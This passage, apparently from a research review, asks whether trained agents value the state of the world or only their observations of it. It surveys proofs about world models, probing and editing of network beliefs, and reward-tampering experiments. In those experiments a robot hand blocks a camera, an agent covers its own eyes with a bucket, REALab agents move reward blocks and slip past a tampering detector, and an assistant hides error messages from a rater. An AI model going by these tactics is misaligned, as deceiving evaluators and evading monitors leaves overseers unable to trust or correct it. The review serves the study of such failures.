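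The third hypothesis explains some behaviour that the others don't, but only if the observer limits what ρ can be. Without limits, it can explain nearly anything. Consider an agent that gets 1 if its final belief is exactly 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Waiting is worth 0 to it, since the final reading will change its belief, and filling is worth −0.3. Taping the gauge is worth 0.9, the same as for the observation-valuing agent, even though this agent remembers the tape. A further trial with an early "full" reading would distinguish the two agents, because the observation-valuing agent would still tape the gauge, while this agent would wait in the hope of an "empty" reading that would return its belief to 0.5. But the observer could then invent another ρ that fits both trials.

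Requiring ρ to be convex everywhere or concave everywhere is enough to rule out some behavior. A gauge reading is a garbled dipstick reading, so once the agent has no decisions left to make, every convex ρ makes the dipstick worth at least as much as the gauge. Under every concave ρ, neither reading has positive value, and the dipstick is worth no more than the gauge. An agent that gives up reward for gauge readings but turns down a dipstick reading it could have without giving up any fits neither kind of ρ, and probably values the readings themselves. An observer could go further and allow only a one-parameter family such as bᵏ, estimate k from some of the agent's choices, and use it to predict the rest.

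Economists ran into the same difficulty. Caplin said he had become "obsessed with testability" while working on these models. Researchers cannot always ask people about their feelings when those people would rather not know something. Caplin suggested measuring the relevant mental states through eye tracking, reports of mood and physiological signs, as well as through choices. Researchers could similarly measure a trained network's beliefs from its internal activity, then check whether its choices follow those beliefs when they are false.

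## Whether trained agents represent hidden state

Researchers can record every number a neural network computes, so they can look for an artificial agent's beliefs more directly than economists can look for a person's. An agent cannot value a fact about the world it does not represent in some form. If nothing inside the tank agent depends on whether the tank is full, or on whether an action would fill it, the water cannot influence its choices.

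Researchers may be able to *decode* the water level, meaning that they can compute it from the network's internal activity. This alone does not show that the agent uses the information to choose its actions, and even an agent that does use it may have a goal that doesn't refer to the water. The observation-valuing tank agent, for example, keeps track of the water and acts on what it knows, but only because a full tank makes a "full" reading more likely.

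### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover that knowledge from the agent's choices alone. This reverses inverse reinforcement learning, since the observer assigns the goals and infers what the agent knows about the environment.

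The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the tank's pump sometimes fails, and the agent can drain the tank and try again. The observer sets it an either-or goal: press button A first and then have the pump work at most k times in 50 attempts, or press button B first and then have it work more than k times. The agent has to commit itself with its first action. If the pump works nine times in ten, a competent agent presses B when k is 40 and A when k is 48. It switches somewhere near 45, and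 45 out of 50 gives the observer an estimate of 0.9. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a model of the whole environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate. Fifty attempts take 101 steps in this scheme, one for the button and two for each attempt. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.9, the error is at most 0.045.

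The bound is loose for rare events. If a gauge sticks once in a thousand readings, the estimate could be off by 0.0047, almost five times the true probability, so the agent may never have learned that gauges stick. The theorem also does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent put no limits on any of the probabilities.

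They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem concerns what the agent knows and assumes that it pursues the goals it is given. Richens and colleagues add that the policy only has to encode a model, and that the proof does not show that the agent plans with it. One variant of the result could help with a problem from inverse rational control, where an observer has trouble telling an unusual goal from a false belief. If the agent is only assumed to do well according to its own beliefs, the same method returns the model it believes. An observer could use this to find out whether an agent thinks that taping the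 gauge fills the tank.

Even a perfect model of this kind may leave out the direction of causation, which matters for tampering. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving from state to state don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent could therefore master every goal in an ordinary tank environment without knowing whether the water moves the gauge or the gauge moves the water, but it needs to know this to predict what the tape will do. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt showed that agents that adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment must have learned an approximate causal model, so success under altered conditions is better evidence of causal knowledge than success at many goals.

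### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent with partial observations would have to learn. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the theorem survives, provided that the agent's failure rate is below one half. (An agent that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing.)

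The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This sounds too strong, but it is possible because the goals have no deadline. Once the agent has pressed A or B, its observations are useless, and it can do no better than to act at random until it has made its 50 attempts. The agent needs knowledge only for the first choice, when it has to know how often the pump works but not whether the tank is full. Cifuentes remarks that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and that the theorem might fail if slow agents were penalised.

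The proof shows that a capable agent knows the rules of its world, which is different from having a belief about the world's current state. The theorem's goals refer to true states. Cifuentes notes that they could refer to observations instead, which bears directly on the two hypotheses, and that an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing the underlying world. If the tank's gauge always read "full", an agent could achieve every achievable goal about gauge readings without knowing anything about the water. With a working gauge, the same agent would have to know something about the water, since the water affects the readings. Cifuentes leaves for later work the question of how much an agent would have to know in general.

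### What the agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) approaches the question through memory. It tests agents with bets on future observations: after some history, the agent predicts whether a given series of actions will produce a given kind of observation. If the likelier outcome has probability 0.9 and the agent bets wrong with probability w, its success rate falls below the best possible rate by a fraction of 0.89w. An agent that does well on average must therefore rarely bet wrong when one outcome is nearly certain, though it may often do so when the odds are nearly even.

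Suppose the tank agent has seen "full", "full", "empty" in one case and "empty" three times in the other. The latest reading is the same, but the next reading will be "full" with probability 0.82 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. An agent that remembers only the latest reading has to bet the same way in both. Its best policy is to always bet on "empty", which succeeds 18% of the time in the first case, where it could have succeeded 82% of the time. Its loss, as a fraction of the achievable success rate, averages 39% over the two cases. By Nayebi's theorem, an agent whose average loss is small enough must store the two histories as different memories.

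Simple bets show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments where the same history calls for the same bets, even though the probabilities differ. To estimate the probabilities, an experimenter can let the agent choose between betting on the reading and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeat this with different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. Amin and Singh's method for measuring rewards uses the same technique.

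Because every test concerns future readings, the theorem implies only that an agent must distinguish histories that lead to different readings. An agent whose gauge was taped from the start would again not need to track the water. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember no more than the tests require, their memories differ only in how they label things. A state-valuing agent and an observation-valuing agent could both meet these conditions with the same memory, and then nobody could tell them apart by inspecting it.

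*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also moves the analysis from how agents respond to goals to how they turn histories into memories. It considers agents that see only their own experience, so anything they know about their environment must be in their memory. It then examines what further conditions would let someone decode the effects of actions from that memory.

### Finding beliefs inside networks

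Theorems about what agents must know don't establish what training produces, so researchers have also examined trained agents. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to estimate the value of each action in four environments. They computed or approximated the correct belief at every step and measured how many bits of information the network's memory contained about it.

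In one environment, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor 50 squares long, and must remember this until it gets there. No network whose memory held less than 5 bits about the belief earned the maximum reward, and the best held about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67. In another, the agent climbs a mountain guided only by a noisy reading of its altitude, without knowing which way it is facing. The agents' reward rose sharply as the information their memory held about the belief rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

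Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the agent's memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the agent had found the best policy. The result suggests a test for the tank. Researchers could train two agents in a world where the gauge is often visibly stuck, rewarding one for the water level and the other for the gauge reading. Whenever the gauge is stuck, the water level is irrelevant to the second agent's reward, so its memory of the water should fade. A network that had lost track of the water would be hard to describe as wanting a full tank, but one that kept track of it might still want either a full tank or a full reading.

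Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal observer would hold while reading these sequences form a fractal inside it. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal values to these beliefs, and the map's output formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, and it vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

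Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. In a second process with many such beliefs, the distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the differences between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented more than its prediction of the next symbol. However, it still represented a summary of future symbols, and these networks took no actions and received no rewards.

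*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a network computes its beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all earlier symbols at once. Its attention mechanism, which collects information from earlier positions, starts from the prior belief and adds the shift that each symbol would have caused on its own, with less weight for older symbols. In the tank example, old readings are as good as new ones, so they would get equal weight, and two "full" readings would give 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3, which isn't a probability. A later layer converts the sum into something close to the correct belief. Researchers who looked only at the earlier stage would see a different fractal and might conclude that the network had the wrong beliefs.

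### Why decoding proves little by itself

To test whether a trained agent represents hidden state, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. But a powerful enough probe can compute the fact itself. If a network only stored every gauge reading, for example, a probe could learn to count the readings and output the correct belief, even though the network never computed it.

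Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained agents on many variants of a task so that the agents learned to work out which variant they faced. They chose tasks for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs and policy. When the task was to choose between two slot machines, they could map the memories of untrained networks onto the ideal beliefs with little error. These networks had learned nothing about slot machines, but their memories still carried traces of what had happened.

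Kuo and colleagues therefore went beyond decoding. They trained one network to translate the agent's internal states into ideal beliefs and another to translate back, and checked whether acting on the translated states earned the same reward. Ordinary agents came close to the best possible reward in most tasks, but the ideal beliefs translated poorly into the agents' internal states, which held details of the history that the ideal beliefs left out. When agents had an added component that learned to predict the next observation and reward, their internal states translated well in both directions.

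The difference affected behaviour in harder tasks. In one, only one of ten slot machines is good, and an eleventh pays little, but the size of its payment shows which one is good. The ordinary agent learned to play the eleventh machine first but didn't use the information consistently, while the predicting agent learned the best policy. Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger moves and listening is 70% accurate, then tested them with listening 80% accurate. The predicting agent averaged −15.9 and the ordinary agent −25.6.

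*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found that agents trained only on reward often fail to represent part of the hidden state, using tasks whose hidden state follows the rules of a small abstract machine. For 106 of these machines, a linear probe found a gap in what the trained agent represented, and a more powerful probe closed only three of the gaps. Probing during random play instead of the agent's own play exposed ten more, because the agent had been visiting a narrow set of situations that made the probe look more accurate than it was. In one task, every probe did no better than chance, although direct training on the hidden state reached perfect accuracy, so the state was learnable but reward had not taught it. In other tasks, every probe could read the state, so something other than a lack of information held the agents back.

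Those results make a failed search more informative, provided that researchers have tried several probes and several kinds of situation. They also show that an agent can earn reward without the belief that an ideal agent would have, so before attributing a belief-dependent reward to an agent, researchers should check that its internal beliefs resemble the ones in their formula.

### Whether networks use what probes find

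Researchers test whether a network uses some piece of information by changing it inside the network and observing the effect. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this with two *world models*, networks that learn to simulate an environment so that an agent can practise in the simulation. Both had learned the video games Breakout and Pong from images. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other, while probes on untrained models or on the raw image did worse than always guessing the average. The probes were nearly perfect for the paddle and the score, but so were probes on the raw image, so those results don't show what the models learned.

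Zhang then pushed one model's internal state along the direction that a probe used to read the ball's position. The harder the push, the more the model's predictions changed (correlation 0.97), and Zhang concludes that the model uses the representation. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because pushing a network harder in almost any direction is likely to change its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also did not check whether the simulated ball had moved to where the edit should have put it, only how much the predictions changed.

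*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more demanding test on an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's planned route, then added the probes' direction vectors to the agent's activations to make it represent a particular route. This changed the agent's behaviour over whole episodes. Because the researchers chose the route before they made the edit, the result is much harder to explain as general disruption. It shows that the agent acts on its plan. A plan is closer to a goal than a map is, but knowing that the agent plans to push a box left doesn't explain why it wants the box there.

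An edit may also keep affecting a model after it has moved to different directions in the model's memory. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) studied a recurrent world model that watches two moving objects and then continues the scene for 12 steps without further input. They had found in earlier work that a single edit along four directions in the model's 192-number memory could change an object's velocity, and that the simulated future followed the new velocity. In the new study, between 0.8% and 13.7% of the change still lay in the original four directions after one step, while between 86.9% and 97.4% lay in the directions that those four turn into when the network processes its own memory. The velocity information still affected the simulation, but a probe fitted at the moment of the edit would have read the wrong directions.

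At least some networks use the state that researchers can decode from them. World models are convenient for showing this because they only predict, but that also means they have no goals that could involve the state.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes on a single agent. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in text-based mazes, one move at a time. They let the model see the whole maze, partly because the language models they had observed, including leading ones, did badly when part of the grid was hidden. Poor performance would have made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of purpose.

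The model's moves became less accurate as mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Its behaviour was less consistent when the maze contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. If there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to treat keys in games as valuable.

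They then trained probes to identify what was in each square from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A linear probe correctly identified about 39% of squares in mid-sized mazes, and a more flexible one about 76%. The decoded maps were blurry, but on average they put the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. After the model had reasoned, map accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. As the model reasons, its activity seems to lose information about the maze and gain information about the next move, so probe results depend on when researchers record the activity.

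The decoded maps can show whether a move that was wrong in the real maze was right in the maze as the model represented it, which behaviour alone cannot show. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That reading is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards a target, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right in any slightly different maze. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one (87% of moves were right in the real maze and 82.5% in the decoded maze). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced each blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate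 positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze, though allowing more positions automatically makes more moves count as right.

Direct edits gave less support. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model changed its moves only when they did this in all layers together, and only at the words describing the maze or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the moves, so the experiment gave no sign that the model was using that copy of the map.

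The probe for the goal square also recovered only the location of the square that the instructions told the model to reach. The researchers discovered one of the model's own inclinations, a preference for keys, by watching its behaviour.

### Whether the goal refers to the state

None of these experiments separated the agent's observations from the state of the world. The grid that GPT-OSS-20B saw was both the state of its world and its observation of that state, so a model whose aim was to reach the goal square would have made the same moves as one whose aim was for the text to show it there. Even where edits prove that a network uses its representation of the world, that result is consistent with both hypotheses.

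Editing could still help to separate them. Suppose researchers can write a belief about the water into the tank agent, in a case where it has to wait or fill the tank without any further information. With β = 5, the agents fill the tank with these probabilities:

| Gauge | Belief that the tank is full | State-valuing agent | Observation-valuing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
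| Working | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Stuck on "full" | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Stuck on "full" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

When the gauge works, editing the agent's representation of the hidden state strongly affects the choices of both the observation-valuing and the state-valuing agent. Researchers would learn that the edit works but almost nothing about the goal. If the agent knows that the gauge is stuck, the same edit changes only the state-valuing agent's choices. This is the dipstick experiment carried out inside the network, except that the agent need not trust anybody's measurement. It also avoids the objection that goals cannot be read off a network's weights, because the evidence is still what the agent chooses.

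It is hard to know what the edit has changed. While the gauge works, the probability that the agent gives to a "full" reading is a linear function of its belief that the tank is full, so a linear probe trained to find the belief about the water could find the prediction about the gauge instead and do equally well. An edit along that probe's direction might change the prediction but not the belief. Researchers can separate the two only by including cases in which the gauge is stuck or taped when they train the probe. The agent must also have encountered such cases, or it may never have learned to represent the water and the reading separately.

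An agent that valued its own belief would behave like the state-valuing agent in every row of the table. Researchers could detect it by offering the edit as an option, which should tempt this agent for the same reason that taping the gauge and forgetting would.

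## Agents trained with sensors or evaluators that can be misled

Editing a network's beliefs distinguishes the hypotheses only where the sensor reading can differ from the state of the world. Since 2017, researchers have trained agents in such conditions. The agents could raise their reward by changing how things looked to themselves or their evaluators, and many did.

### A robot hand, a bucket and some movable blocks

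Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without writing a reward function. A person watched two short clips of the agent and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent on it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to people watching the robot from a single viewpoint. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

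The robot's reward depended on how its hand looked to the people judging it. If its inputs were the positions of its joints and the object, it never saw the camera image, and for the robot, having its hand between the camera and the object was a fact about the world. The white lines don't settle what the robot had been pursuing either, because they changed what people rewarded, and further training under a new reward would change the behaviour of almost any agent.

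*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) puts the misleading sensor on the agent itself. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. This is a small, learnable version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. A hidden score counts the plants that really are watered. The paper trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned a high reward but a poor hidden score, because they used the bucket instead of watering the plants.

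Leike and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is unfair because the agent cannot know that the bucket square only alters its view and is not, say, the switch for a sprinkler. The agent could find out by leaving the square, since after 50 steps under the bucket about 78% of the plants that were wet at the start would have dried out. But the training reward counted only the plants that looked watered, so this discovery would not have mattered to the agent's training.

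Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) moved the problem into a simulated 3D world called REALab. They observe that ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot interfere with, whereas a real agent shares a world with the people and machines that score it. In REALab, the reward reaches the agent as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can pick up. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

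In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Source of training feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average apple score |
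|---|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | Reward shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with detector | Same, minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | Supervisor's approval of each action, shown by the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | Approval of a separately drawn action, shown by the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |

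The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on examples of tampering, and it caught nearly all of the tampering by another standard agent. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and evaded the detector in 46% of episodes.

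The approval agents received a score for each action that already took its long-term consequences into account, so they learned to maximise only the next score. They gathered apples until their path happened to bring them beside a block, and then they picked it up. (The table gives the results for one learning algorithm. With another, the approval agent tampered in 26% of episodes and the decoupled one in 12%.)

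With decoupling, the agent performs one action and asks for approval of another, drawn independently from the same policy, and training reinforces the action it asked about. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between gathering apples, with a true approval of 1, and moving a block, with a true approval of 0, and moving the block adds 5 to whatever score appears next. Ordinary training gives moving the block a score of 5 and gathering apples a score of 1. With decoupling, the extra 5 is added half the time whichever action the agent asks about, so gathering apples averages 3.5 and moving the block averages 2.5, which preserves the true difference of 1. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, so it would not cover a case where moving the block overwrote all scores with one number.

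These comparisons show that the feedback caused the tampering, since the task and the world were the same throughout. They are weaker evidence of what the agents had learned to pursue. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep it working.

### Raters who see part of each episode

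The people who judged the robot hand saw only one side of the scene. Lang and colleagues analyze the effects of training on the judgments of an evaluator who also has to guess part of what happened. The evaluator compares the logs of two episodes and prefers the one that seems to have the higher return, or total reward. The training method wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything.

Let G be an episode's true return and G_obs the return the rater expects after reading the log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same episode always produces the same log, and comparisons are unlimited, the learned reward favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. An episode's overestimation and underestimation errors are

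E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better to the rater than the reference policy does, and the rater overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy is truly worse than the reference policy, and the rater underestimates it less.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who uses their whole weekly hour with an advisor to prove how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

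The main theorem is that if training selects a policy that is best by the ratings but not truly best, and the truly best policy is not rated best, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures relative to the truly best one. The reason is short. Write J and J_obs for a policy's average true and rated returns, and put bars over the errors for their averages. Then

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

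The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher. Either Ē⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification.

With numbers added, the example of the assistant that can hide error messages shows both failures. The assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the return, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the assistant having stopped after installing the driver, so the rater's expected return is 1 − 6h. The table gives the average returns in two cases.

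| Choice after the driver | True return, success probability 0.5 | Rated return, h = 0.5 | True return, success probability 0.1 | Rated return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, the best policy is to install and show errors, but the ratings favour installing and hiding them. The rater overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But this rater is so suspicious of a quiet log that stopping gets a very low rating. The result is overjustification, as training selects an agent that attempts the installation anyway and shows any errors.

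Hiding errors scores higher than showing them when the rater prefers a quiet log to an error message, which happens when 1 − 6h > −4, or h < 5/6. If the rater's extra penalty for hiding is r instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). Lang and colleagues checked this by learning rewards from a simulated rater's choices and computing the best policy for each. The policy switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

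An agent can meet either definition without any beliefs about the rater, because the definitions compare returns and ratings. An agent that appends the error-hiding instruction to every command out of habit meets the definition of deceptive inflation just as one that plans to mislead does.

### When the true return can be recovered

Lang and colleagues also ask what a learning system could infer if it knew exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log. From the rater's choices, the system could infer the average return of the episodes the rater thinks might have produced each log, up to a constant added to all the averages. Two return functions that give the same averages always produce the same choices, so the system could not tell them apart.

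This sounds hopeless for any log that two different episodes share, but returns cannot vary freely. Each is a sum of rewards for the states the agent passed through, and the same states turn up in other episodes. Let B be the matrix of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each log and a column for each episode, and Γ the matrix that adds up state rewards into returns. The changes that the rater's choices cannot detect are

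ker B ∩ im Γ

which is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero for every log and that some set of state rewards can produce. The true return is identifiable, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains nothing but zero.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and its true value is 11 either way. A rater who considers the two cases equally likely would make the same choices if a success with errors suppressed were worth 21 and an ordinary one 1, because the average would still be 11. A system that modelled the rater perfectly could therefore learn those wrong values and train the agent to suppress errors.

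In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and may then install the package NumPy. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent asks for a verbose one, so a quiet success looks the same as a decision to stop. The return can still be recovered in this case, because only one way of shifting the returns would go undetected, and no set of state rewards can produce that shift.

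Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases. Training that ignored the rater's limited view never found the best policy, while training that accounted for it did so in three cases. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's choices had left the return ambiguous. When the return is identifiable, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Getting even a roughly right model is probably the harder part, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody reading a long log assigns a probability to everything that might have happened.

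### Monitors that read everything

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, avoid modelling the rater. They restate Lang and colleagues' result as an inequality: a truly worse policy can be rated best only if the evaluation errs in its favour by at least as much as its true return falls short. They try to keep the agent from benefiting from that error by penalising deception. A second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and writes a critique, and a third, the verifier, checks the critique against the record. The agent loses reward for each deception the verifier confirms. The monitor gains reward for a confirmed critique and loses it for a false accusation or a missed deception. Both models keep learning, because a stronger agent can learn to get around a fixed monitor, as the REALab agent did with the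 detector.

Suppose an evaluator who sees only the gauge rewards the tank agent. Taping the gauge is worth 0.8 to the agent and filling the tank is worth 0.52, so filling becomes the better choice if taping always brings a penalty above 0.28. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires a larger penalty, one that exceeds the whole difference in evaluation error, which is 0.58 here. They also prove that the guarantee can still hold when the verifier makes mistakes, provided that its average error on any critique is less than half the reward for a correct one and the penalties remain large enough.

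With small language models as agents, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing test. It also raised success without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task. These results are good evidence that giving the evaluator a wider view changes the agents' behaviour. They cannot show that the agents now care about the task, because an agent that cares only about its score would also stop deceiving a monitor that reliably catches it.

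### Observations as training goals

So far, a reward for appearances was a mistake or a deliberate trap. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, use one on purpose, to train language-model agents without any tasks written by people. A program explores a text-based world at random and records what it sees. Each recorded observation that reliably recurs when the program repeats the same actions becomes a goal. The agent starts from the same place as the program did and receives

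rₜ = 1 if o(sₜ) matches the target observation o*, and 0 otherwise

where the match is a comparison of the two texts. Despite the method's name, this is an observation-based reward. Lei and colleagues use observations because the full state is often inaccessible, and they limit the method to environments where an observation is a reliable proxy for the state that matters.

The tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of scientific experiments. On its own, the training helped in three of four comparisons and hurt in one. As preparation for ordinary training on human-written tasks, it helped every time. The success rate of Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models tested, rose from 86% to 92% on household tasks and from about 50% to 56% on scientific ones.

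These gains show that the agents learned useful skills by chasing observations, but not that they want observations. In these worlds, an agent usually sees the right text by reaching the right state, just as one usually gets a "full" reading by filling the tank. Researchers could test the agents by adding a command that prints whatever the agent types. An agent that wants the matching text could then type out its target without reaching the right state, provided it knew that the printed text would count as an observation.

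### Valuing an appearance or repeating what produced it

If training rewards an appearance, behaviour that produces the appearance will score well. This explains why the tomato agent stands under the bucket, but it does not show whether the agent's goal is to make the plants look watered. The agent may have learned only to go to a certain square, which would earn the same reward during training. After training, when the agent can no longer learn from reward, researchers can distinguish the two possibilities by changing what produces the appearance.

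| Change after training | Agent with a habit of going to the bucket's square | Agent that values watered-looking plants | Agent that values watered plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bucket moves | Goes to the old square | Goes to the bucket | Waters the plants |
| The bucket stops altering the view | Stays on the square | Leaves and waters the plants | Waters the plants |
| Another object has the same effect and is closer | Ignores it | Uses it | Waters the plants |

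The agents would have to know about each change. A habit could also be tied to the sight of the bucket rather than its position. It would then persist after the move, and only the other two changes would expose it.

Neither the tomato results nor the REALab scores come from a test of this kind, since in both cases the researchers measured the agents on the task they were trained on. The closest evidence comes from the approval agents in REALab, which picked up blocks only when they happened to pass them. This looks like a habit triggered by nearby blocks, but training had rewarded these agents only for maximising the next score, so an agent that cared only about its next reading would do the same. The agent that got past the detector changed its method over a long course of further training. The case for a goal would be much stronger if an already trained agent had switched methods on meeting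 the detector.

In another *AI Safety Gridworlds* experiment, the same two algorithms learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge. When Leike and colleagues shifted the bridge by one square, the agents averaged below −70 in a world where reaching the goal earns +50, and some walked straight into the lava. Agents that brittle would probably also fail to follow the bucket if somebody moved it. That failure would not prove that they had no goal, because an agent whose goal was to make the plants look watered might be unable to find its way in a new layout. A fair test needs agents that can cope with change, and many of the early ones could not.

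Failure to learn can also look like tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a small grid three internal "needs" in addition to a task, which was to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The needs start at 0.5 and grow slowly, and seeing new places, picking things up and opening doors reduce them. Let D be the sum of their squares. The agent's extra reward at each step is the fall in D, so over an episode of T steps the rewards add up to

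(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

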